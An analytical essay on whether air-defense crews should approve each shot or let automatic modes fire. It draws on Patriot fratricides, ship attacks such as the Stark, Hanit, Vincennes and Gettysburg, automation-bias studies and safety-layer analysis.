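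The Defense Science Board says that Patriot engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area it was assigned to defend. If so, the weapon that hit the headquarters either was not a ballistic missile or landed outside those areas. The Air Force's order could be blamed for the hit only if a battery could have reached the weapon and was waiting for permission to fire, and there is no evidence of that.

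### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of Patriot's engagements in 2003 look inconsistent. Hawley wrote in 2017 that two of 11 ballistic missile engagements were fratricides, whereas the Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and three fratricide incidents. Hawley's 2007 review explains most of the difference. American units carried out 11 engagements in all, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. At least one of the 11 was not a ballistic missile engagement, because the battery that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile.

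In the Board's third incident, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf, and the pilot destroyed the radar's dish with an anti-radar missile. Nobody was hurt. The Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar was American, but Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad to have one less radar aiming at him. Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly jets regularly, and some pilots dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and maneuvered hard to escape. A friendly-fire problem can therefore weaken the defense even if crews never change the mode, because frightened pilots may attack the radars.

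The sources also differ slightly on how well Patriot did against real missiles. Hawley's review counts nine successes, while the Board was confident of eight and judged the ninth probable. A CENTCOM spokeswoman told Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the batteries had also not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

Patriot's 18 percent rate of friendly-fire engagements doesn't tell us how often the computer was wrong. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, but American batteries fired only 11 times, so almost all of those tracks either disappeared or were ones that crews declined to shoot at. Crews had been catching the system's mistakes for weeks before they missed the two that led to friendly-fire engagements.

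### USS Stark

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon, according to Norsk luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), a commentary on friendly fire in the region.

The *Stark* is the clearest case of a crew holding back automatic fire for fear of hitting the wrong aircraft. The ship had a Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that saved the *Gravely* in 2024. The *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He also said there was no time to switch it to automatic when the attack came.

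The crew had warning of the jet, though not of the missiles. More than an hour before the attack, the ship received word from an American radar plane that a lone aircraft, "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", was flying in its general direction, according to the official chronology reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987). The *Stark* picked up the jet on its own radar at 70 nautical miles. When the jet switched on its radar at 27 nautical miles, the crew judged that it was searching rather than aiming.

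The U.S. Naval Institute published a minute-by-minute account of the last minutes before the missiles hit. At 9:07 p.m. the officer in charge of the weapons, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, noticed that the jet had changed course. Somebody called for the captain but could not find him. At 9:08 the ship radioed the jet to ask who it was, just as the pilot was firing his second missile. The crew got permission to arm the decoy launchers and put the Phalanx in standby. At 9:09 a lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer directing the defense. The first missile to hit did not explode, but the second exploded when it hit 25 seconds later.

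Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal investigation, blamed serious failures of command and accused Brindel of "laxness". He concluded that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have protected it from the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Navy let Brindel and Moncrief resign without courts-martial.

Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the failure. Concern for friendly aircraft explains why the gun was normally in manual, which was defensible in a busy waterway where most aircraft were harmless. But that concern doesn't explain why nobody changed the setting as an armed jet approached for more than an hour. The crew had assumed the jet was friendly and kept that assumption too long.

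It is also unclear whether automatic mode would have worked. Even in manual, the Phalanx should have sounded an alarm when its radar began tracking something, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had not (*Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). They added that they had no evidence the gun would have failed to fire if the crew had switched it to automatic in time. But a gun that doesn't detect a missile can't shoot at it in any mode, so the missing alarm is a reason to be careful about blaming the deaths on manual mode.

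### INS Hanit

On July 14, 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, a C-802 cruise missile hit the stern of the Israeli corvette *Hanit* about ten miles off the coast, killing four sailors. The attackers had fired two missiles from the shore, and the other struck a small merchant ship farther out. The *Hanit* was equipped to defend itself, with 64 Barak missiles for shooting down incoming weapons, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jammers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006).

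None of that was ready. Israeli investigators found that the navy had left the ships' systems in standby because it had no intelligence about anti-ship missiles and so had not defined them as a threat, Globes reported. The *Hanit*'s sensors did detect the missile, but the operators had only about 20 seconds to react. That is close to the 26 seconds or so that the earlier formula gives for a subsonic sea-skimmer first seen at 16 km, the ship's distance from shore.

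The intelligence failure was partly avoidable. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee, led by Brigadier General Nir Maor, found that the navy had once held information that could have led it to suspect Hezbollah had such missiles. Greenberg adds in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that military intelligence ignored an officer's warnings.

An electronics officer on board had also deactivated the Barak system and later lost his post for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz won't oust Navy officers*. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing the trade paper Defense News, says the officer had put the active defenses in standby without telling the ship's commander. As with the Patriot launchers in 2003, someone in command apparently misunderstood the weapons' state, although on the *Hanit* the mistake left the ship undefended instead of causing a launch.

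Distrust of the automation does not appear to have been the main reason the navy left its defenses off. According to a Defense News article reposted on StrategyPage, Maor's team found no technical errors in the Barak system, and he described the technical issues as negligible beside failures of concept, operation and command. Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, reported that the military's statement attributed the failure to the forces' poor grasp of the operational situation. The navy was complacent about the enemy and left the defenses off because it did not expect to need them.

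The *Hanit* is therefore weak evidence against manual approval. An alert crew with the Barak missiles ready might have shot the missile down in 20 seconds, even with a person approving each launch. American destroyer captains in the Red Sea decided in less time than that and still shot missiles down. Automatic mode would have been quicker, but it would not have helped the *Hanit* either, because the system was deactivated.

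### What the ship cases can support

In a 1994 thesis at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, John Schulte statistically compared anti-ship missile attacks on ships that defended themselves with attacks on ships that could have but did not. The missiles hit the ships that did not defend themselves much more often.

This is good evidence that defending a ship works, but we can't use it to measure how much manual control weakens the defense. A ship that fails to shoot has usually been surprised, and a surprised crew also fails to launch decoys, jam the missile's seeker or turn the ship, all of which raises the hit rate. The *Stark* is in the second group along with any ship whose radar was broken or whose crew never saw the missile. To isolate the effect of manual approval, we would need attacks in which an alert crew had a good track and working weapons but could not approve the shots fast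 enough. Neither the *Stark* nor the *Hanit* was such a case.

The attacks on the *Stark* and the *Hanit* also don't test the claim that numbers will overwhelm a crew working manually, because neither was a saturation attack. The *Stark* faced two missiles, and the *Hanit* faced at most two, one of which hit another vessel. Two operators taking 20 seconds per decision would have no trouble with two subsonic missiles that they saw at the horizon. Both attacks are relevant to a more basic danger, that a restriction suited to a quiet day can stay in place when an attack begins.

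### Fifteen missile tracks at once

Of these cases, the closest to a crew refusing automatic fire in a mass attack came the day after White's death, and it was probably a false alarm. According to Riggs's sources in the Army, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screens of Echo Battery, the unit that had shot White down. The battery had lost contact with the command center and could not ask for confirmation. It had the authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and did nothing. The sources said the tracks were believed to be friendly aircraft.

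In automatic mode with its launchers ready, Echo Battery might have fired at all 15 tracks, using 30 interceptors at two per track. It could have killed more coalition aircrew in a few minutes than Patriot did in the rest of the war. If the tracks had been real missiles, the battery would have let all 15 pass without firing.

We can estimate how sure the officers needed to be. Suppose that all 15 tracks are either missiles or friendly aircraft, that an interceptor is equally likely to hit either, and that shooting down one aircraft is as bad as letting *C* missiles through. If *p* is the chance that the tracks are missiles, firing is the better choice only when:

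**p > C / (1 + C)**

With *C* at 10, the officers should have fired only if they were more than 91 percent sure that the missiles were real. They had good reason to be far less sure. Their battalion had been seeing false tracks for weeks, and their own battery had killed a Navy pilot the night before because of one. Iraq was also very unlikely to have fired 15 missiles at one time. CENTCOM's spokeswoman later counted 15 for the whole war, including nine that Patriot destroyed and six it did not engage.

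That reasoning depends on the enemy. On the first night of a war against a country with hundreds of ballistic missiles, a crew should expect to see 15 tracks at once. But the same officers, having recently seen the same false alarms, could easily hold their fire again.

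## Whether crews judge targets better than the automation

The officers of Echo Battery were probably right to ignore 15 missile tracks that automatic mode might have fired on. If crews often judge that well under pressure, the benefit could partly offset the time manual approval takes. The fourth premise, however, is that crews under heavy attack do not tell friend from enemy well enough to make up for the missiles they fail to engage.

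### What people can add

Patriot's computer compares a track's speed, altitude and path with stored criteria. The officers could also consider their recent false alarms and how few missiles Iraq had been firing. A crew may also know that a strike force is due back or that the radar has been unreliable since morning. Hawley's complaint that the firing logic was "brittle" applies best when the stored criteria leave out useful evidence like this.

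People can sometimes use such knowledge very quickly. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide. In his account, experts notice cues, recognize a pattern they have met before, recall what worked then, and imagine carrying it out before they act. They seldom list their options and score each one. They also notice when something doesn't fit. But an operator who has never met a false track caused by interference has no pattern to recall, and will probably mistake it for a missile.

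Comparing a crew with a computer takes two numbers, the share of real threats each fires on and the share of friendly tracks. A crew that fires on fewer friendly aircraft may simply be more cautious. Psychologists separate caution from discrimination with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(share of threats fired on) − z(share of friendly tracks fired on)**

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the judge is better at telling the two groups apart. In this invented example, only the last column measures skill:

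| Who decides | Fires on threats | Fires on friendly tracks | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 95% | 5% | 3.29 |
| Computer with stricter criteria | 89.2% | 2% | 3.29 |
| Careful crew | 90% | 2% | 3.34 |
| Hurried crew | 85% | 4% | 2.79 |

The careful crew fires on far fewer friendly aircraft than the computer does at its normal setting, but it is hardly any better at telling friendly aircraft from missiles. Engineers could get almost the same result, without the delay, by tightening the computer's criteria. The hurried crew is worse than the computer, whatever the computer's setting. A crew justifies the time it takes only if it adds information the computer lacks and uses it correctly under attack.

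### The *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, but its crew had only one suspicious aircraft to judge. The Navy's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat.

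According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the Vincennes' computerized defense system, Aegis, correctly showed the airliner flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data and concluded that the plane was flying at a fighter's speed and descending toward them.

The crew also misidentified the airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian transponder code soon after it took off from Bandar Abbas. An operator had also picked up a military code from a plane on the ground there and attributed it to the airliner. The officer coordinating the air defense accepted that one plane was sending both codes because Iranian military aircraft were known to do so. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule to make sure, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room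 was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

People can add context by looking up a flight schedule, but here doing so made the crew more confident in a mistake. The captain's standard of proof also mattered, because it in effect required evidence that the airliner was harmless. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the crew was under severe stress and that the captain never got the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

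The crew had better data than it used. An automatic mode that used the recorded speed and climb might have held fire, depending on its criteria, but the case doesn't prove that the computer would have done better.

### Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but the operator was dealing with only one target.

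Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, leaving its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message never got through. He fired without permission, less than a minute after detecting the plane. A Revolutionary Guard general had earlier said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran was investigating its own forces, so these details deserve some caution.

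If the account is right, an automatic mode would have used the same false bearing. A person had a better chance of catching the error, because several other airliners had left the same airport safely that morning. The rules also required a second person's approval, but that safeguard depended on a working communications link and on the operator waiting if the link failed.

### The *Gettysburg*

In the Red Sea in December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at them. They destroyed the first jet, whose two aviators ejected in time. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

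The attack on the carrier's group involved fairly few weapons. An American official told TWZ that the ships had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air (TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Two operators taking 20 seconds per decision could normally handle that many. The investigation found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown (Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

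The equipment made their job much harder. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, a data network that friendly units use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening, according to Air Force Times. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and people aboard the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

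The crew's ignorance of the broken interrogator may have done more harm than the fault itself. Suppose a working interrogator gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. If a track is equally likely to be either, the lack of a reply makes it 95 percent likely to be a missile. If the interrogator is dead, no track replies, and the chance stays at 50 percent. A crew that doesn't know the interrogator is dead can therefore reason correctly from the screen and still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

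People elsewhere in the group had evidence of the mistake almost at once. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the minute of the first launch, the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols where an enemy missile had supposedly been. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer supervising the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. Automatic mode relies on people to stop bad shots, so these failures are a reason for caution about human vetoes as well as human approval.

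The Navy investigators still held the captain responsible, judging his decision wrong on the information available to him. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", or crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy later found the identification problem across its fleet and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

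### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. There were early rumors that a ground-based system such as Patriot was responsible.

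Within two days, suspicion had moved to a pilot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. An Iranian drone had also just killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait.

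A fighter pilot can fly close enough to look at a target, which a Patriot crew cannot do. Unconfirmed video suggests that the F/A-18 was close enough for its pilot to see the F-15Es (Newdick, 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*). A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. His only suggestion was that a ground controller had led the pilot to expect an enemy, and he found even that barely plausible. Visual identification has failed before. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s looked at two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and then shot them down, killing 26 people.

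It is unclear how long the pilot had to decide or what his instruments showed. It is also unclear whether the American jets were transmitting their identification codes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

The investigation has not produced a public explanation. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) had stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the jets down, but the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists them only as friendly-fire losses over Kuwait. If the pilot account is right, this was a human misjudgment in the air and should not count against automatic ground defenses.

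American forces lost another jet this way on December 4, 2026, when an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches. The pilot ejected safely. CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft was responsible (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is still open, and CENTCOM has not explained who or what misidentified the jet.

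### Why these cases give no error rate

A person apparently chose to fire in each of these cases, except possibly the F-16 case, whose cause is still unclear. This doesn't show that people judge targets worse than computers, because correct decisions not to fire seldom make the news, nor do the many friendly aircraft that crews identify without trouble. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* incident, but nobody has published how many friendly tracks the crews judged correctly during those attacks.

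Friendly shootdowns are so rare that even knowing the denominator wouldn't help much in comparing crews with the automation. In 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties. If we treat such shootdowns as independent random events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. One crew or computer could be ten times as safe as another, and data from a whole war might not be enough to prove it. A fair test would have the crew and the software judge the same tracks, friendly and hostile, with the same information and deadlines.

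The cases do undermine a weaker but common assumption, that requiring human approval will keep friendly and civilian aircraft safe. In all of them, people fired when they should have held back, which is the mistake manual control is mainly supposed to prevent. None of them was facing a saturation attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* and the operator in Tehran were each judging one aircraft. Accuracy would probably be worse with dozens of tracks on the screen, as it was for the volunteers who judged 36 simulated objects instead of 12.

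### Identification aids and time pressure

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, though usually with volunteers and simpler tasks. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid for individual soldiers. It could confirm a friend who carried a working transponder but labeled everyone else "unknown", whether friend, enemy or civilian. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task without the aid and with it at different levels of reliability. The experimenters told half of them how reliable the aid was.

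Those people adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed. Reliance on the aid's feedback correlated with trust in that feedback, but not with beliefs about the aid's reliability. This fits the *Gettysburg* case well. A crew needs to know how reliable an "unknown" label is at the time, on the equipment they are using, and a general warning that the system can fail may not change what people do.

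Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure*, found that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time to decide. This can be sensible, since following a good aid is better than guessing. But it weakens the case for manual approval in a large raid, where the crew is supposed to be an independent check. As deadlines shorten, the crew will tend to follow the computer's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and each decision will still take several seconds.

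A crew that switched to manual control out of distrust might instead keep refusing recommendations, including good ones. The experiments on hurried volunteers don't show which habit would be stronger, and the answer could depend on whether the crew has just heard about a shootdown.

Experience with AI also changes how people treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but the pattern suggests that a short course on an automated weapon could leave operators overconfident in it.

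*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews in which 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. "Incomplete understanding of how the system works" ranked highest, averaging 6.9. Automation bias, meaning uncritically accepting the system's recommendations, averaged only 3.0. Warrant officers who specialize in the system worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The rankings also don't measure actual errors. Still, it would be a bad sign if the people most likely to over-trust the system were also the least concerned about doing so.

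### Taking over from the computer

Manual reversion often requires someone who has been watching an automatic system to start making its decisions. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this transition. People made navigation decisions with an expert system whose role ranged from no help to full automation. Two of the arrangements were close to Patriot's two modes. In one, the computer acted only if the person agreed, and in the other, it acted unless the person vetoed it.

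When the expert system failed, people who had been working under full automation took longer to make decisions themselves than those who had worked manually, and they understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working through a problem to passively watching the system's solution. These problems were less severe under partial automation.

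*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) supports the general pattern with combined results from 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analyzing information.

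Patriot's semi-automatic mode is already past that boundary because the computer still recommends the shots. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic makes operators more active, but it doesn't make them work out for themselves what is on the screen. To get the full benefit seen in manual conditions, a crew would have to classify at least some tracks before looking at the recommendation, and there is no time for that in a large raid.

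An operator who has watched a quiet automatic display for hours may have lost track of the current situation. A few minutes of active work and a good briefing could correct that, if the attack leaves time for them. But an operator who has rarely made identification decisions may lack the skill altogether, and a briefing can't provide it.

### How much practice crews get

Hawley and Mares describe a catch-22 in supervising automation. Engineers automate a task because the computer does it better than people, then leave a person to notice when the computer is wrong. That person needs more expertise than an ordinary operator but has fewer chances to acquire it.

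After the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003, the Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for relying on rote drills where crews needed high-level judgment. The board considered the system too lethal for crews trained to the existing standard. Soldiers compared the basic crew certification to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle situations that were what they seemed, but might struggle with others.

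The Army found this hard to fix. From late 2005 to mid-2006, a Patriot unit prepared to test new software meant to correct problems exposed in Iraq. Hawley and Mares saw that the unit completed its training events, but its individuals and crews missed their performance goals.

By one estimate, a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of supervised practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. That is about two years of full-time effort, but soldiers also maintain equipment, stand guard and do paperwork. An operator who got ten hours of relevant practice a week would need more than nine years. The 15 operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had an average of 2.9 years with Patriot, or about 1,500 hours at that pace. Their trainers averaged 13 years. The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb, but the gap is large enough that assuming more weekly practice would not easily close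 it.

Turnover adds to the problem. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. It concluded that a crew's competence is more than the sum of its members' skills and that ships must train teams as well as individuals. If so, a crew that replaces one person loses more than that person's experience, because the others don't know whether the newcomer will speak up or how seriously to take a doubtful tone of voice. The *Gettysburg* and its carrier group had the same difficulty on a larger scale because the ship had spent so much time away. The ship's sailors and the carrier's staff had passed certification in the kind of backup that investigators said they failed to give.

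These findings weaken the case for relying on human judgment, but they don't strengthen the case for automatic mode as much, because a poorly trained crew is also bad at vetoing the computer's mistakes. In the loss calculation, the error rate on friendly aircraft rises in both modes, and which rises more depends on how often the crew would have caught the error in each mode.

### Switching back in the middle of a raid

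A crew that is in semi-automatic mode when a raid begins can still switch to automatic if it falls behind. But it will then be spending the busiest moment of the battle supervising a mode it may have avoided for months.

If a crew switches to automatic partway through an attack, the tracks left for the computer are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose there are 12 subsonic sea-skimming missiles and 4 friendly aircraft, so a quarter of the tracks are friendly. The crew begins with the clearest targets and approves firing on six of the missiles. Four of the ten remaining tracks, or 40 percent, are now friendly. If the crew then switches to automatic, the computer will act on a group with a higher share of aircraft it might mistake for missiles.

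The timing is also hard to get right. In the earlier salvo, each of the two operators needed 20 seconds per decision, and a missile had to be engaged within 65 seconds to allow one shot or within 51 seconds to allow two. The crew might stop after four approvals, at 40 seconds, and spend the next ten seconds placing an "engage hold" on each friendly aircraft. If it switched to automatic at 50 seconds, the system could still fire twice at each of the other eight missiles. With a 70 percent chance of success per shot, about one of the twelve would get through.

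A crew that kept approving shots until 60 seconds, when it was obviously behind, would have time for only one shot at each of the six remaining missiles, and about three of the twelve would get through. It would also have no time to protect the aircraft before switching. The other crew uses the same equipment and starts in the same mode, but it recognizes the overload 20 seconds earlier and knows what to do before touching the switch.

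Crews need practice in both modes. A crew that never uses automatic mode may not know which tracks the system will fire on first, whether a hold stays in effect when the mode changes, or what an order such as "Bring your launchers to ready" will do. In the interviews by Drzymala and colleagues, failing to keep track of what the system was doing scored 4.3 out of 8, higher than automation bias but well below not understanding the system.

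### Crews who work manually every day

The best reply to the evidence on takeover is that it comes from people who had been monitoring a computer. A crew that routinely approves its own shots has nothing to take over from, so it stays involved and keeps practicing the judgments it will need. The results from Endsley and Kiris's manual group support this, as does the record of the American destroyer captains in the Red Sea, who made the firing decisions themselves. On this view, the danger is in switching suddenly to manual control after a scare, which a force that has always worked manually avoids.

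The reply is reasonable for small and medium raids. Bored supervisors in a laboratory are a poor guide to how an experienced manual crew would perform. But practice doesn't remove the limit on how many decisions two people can make in 65 seconds, so even an excellent manual crew would need to know how to hand some of the work to the computer.

A crew's judgment also depends on what it practices. Crews rarely face real missiles, so they learn mostly from exercises, and operators who approve a long series of correct recommendations there learn to approve recommendations rather than question them. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on. According to Hawley and Mares, soldiers recognize a scenario and begin to game it after about three uses with the same group, so a unit that wants its crews to catch the computer's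 mistakes has to keep inventing new scenarios.

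## Whether disuse works as a safety layer

A crew's judgment can be useful even if it is no better than the computer's. When the crew must approve each shot, an aircraft is shot down by mistake only if the crew and the computer both misidentify it, which is less likely if they tend to make their mistakes on different tracks. Manual approval would then be a *safety layer*, a safeguard that stops a hazard when another part fails and whose own failures are largely independent of that part's.

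Engineers at chemical plants often have to decide whether an operator counts as a safety layer. They use a method called layer of protection analysis, which multiplies rough estimates of how often each part fails. If a tank's level control fails once in ten years and a separate safeguard fails one time in ten, the tank overflows about once in a century. *LOPA*, a summary from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists three conditions for a safeguard. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the accident when it works as designed. It must also be independent of the other safeguards and of the event that started the problem, and auditable, so that people can check whether it works.

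A person can meet these conditions. According to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a basic safety alarm and an operator who responds to it reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, likewise assume that a well-prepared operator fails one time in ten. They think operators can be excellent safeguards, partly because people can recognize a false alarm. This ability is also the main reason to keep an air-defense crew in the firing decision.

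### What manual approval prevents

Manual approval is very effective at preventing mistaken shots because, in semi-automatic mode, the system never fires on a track until someone approves it. An overloaded crew therefore protects some friendly aircraft simply because it doesn't reach their tracks, and an empty control station would prevent every shot, mistaken or correct. Suppose a crew has time for only one track in ten and approves whatever the computer recommends. It still prevents 90 percent of the computer's mistaken shots, the same factor of 10 that a chemical plant would credit to a good operator, but it also prevents 90 percent of the correct shots.

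This protection has an advantage over a veto in automatic mode because it works even if the crew does nothing. To veto a bad shot, a person has to notice it, realize that it is bad and stop it before the interceptor arrives. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, calls this sequence "detect – think – do" and expects a safeguard to cover all of it. Bridges and colleagues want a control-room operator to have more than five minutes, and if experts think the operator has less than 15, they require further evidence before accepting the one-in-ten failure rate. An air-defense crew may have only seconds to veto a launch. By these standards the veto would earn no credit during a raid, so automatic mode with a supervisor is not much safer than automatic mode without one.

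The same time limits are a disadvantage of manual control when the hazard is an incoming missile, because approving a good shot also requires a person to detect, think and act. The crew has about 65 seconds to respond to a subsonic sea-skimmer and nearly six minutes for a slow drone, so only the drone exceeds the five-minute threshold.

The scoring method in *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), by the French industrial-safety institute INERIS, shows how quickly a human safeguard becomes less reliable under load. An operator starts with two points, which correspond to failing between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. Evaluators deduct points if the operator has trouble getting information, diagnosing the problem or acting. They deduct two points for having to manage many tasks at once and two for severe time pressure. A good air-defense crew might keep a point or two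 on a quiet day but would have none left in a saturation attack.

Chemical engineers wrote these rules for plants where trouble usually develops over minutes or hours. American destroyer captains in the Red Sea made successful firing decisions in 15 seconds or less, so the rules don't prove that people can't act that fast. But under the rules, anyone who wants to rely on such fast decisions has to show that people can make them.

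### Why holding fire is not fail-safe

Engineers call a device fail-safe if its failure leaves everything in a safe state. On many trains, a loss of air pressure applies the brakes and stops the train. Plant operators who are unsure about an alarm can often shut the process down, though they lose some production. Disuse seems to follow the same principle, since a crew in doubt doesn't fire.

When a defender stops firing, the attacking missiles keep coming. Once an attack has begun, no firing mode removes both the risk of mistaken shots and the risk of missiles getting through.

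Holding fire is safe when no hostile missiles are in the air. In hindsight, the operator who shot down Flight 752 near Tehran would have lost nothing by waiting. But a crew can't know that waiting is safe until it knows whether it is under attack, and the doubtful track on the screen may be its only evidence.

A crew can sometimes reverse a decision to fire, because Patriot crews can destroy an interceptor in flight. An interceptor traveling at 0.9 km/s takes about 22 seconds to reach an aircraft 20 km away. A crew can't reverse a decision not to fire once the last useful launch time has passed. This difference gives automatic mode a little more margin for error than it seems to have. Depending on that margin would be reckless, though, since nobody stopped the interceptors that killed Lieutenant White in 2003.

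### When the crew and the computer share a mistake

Suppose that 1 track in 100 is false, meaning that the computer shows a missile where there isn't one. If an independent check misses one false track in ten, the share of all tracks that lead to a mistaken shot is:

**0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000**

Now suppose that 80 percent of the false tracks also fool the crew, because the same error produced everything on their screen. The crew approves all of those, and still misses one in ten of the others:

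**0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0082, or 8.2 in 1,000**

Without any check, the figure would be 10 in 1,000. The crew is as careful as before with the tracks it has a chance of catching, but it is now almost useless as a safeguard.

| Share of false tracks that also fool the crew | Mistaken shots per 1,000 tracks | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
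| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
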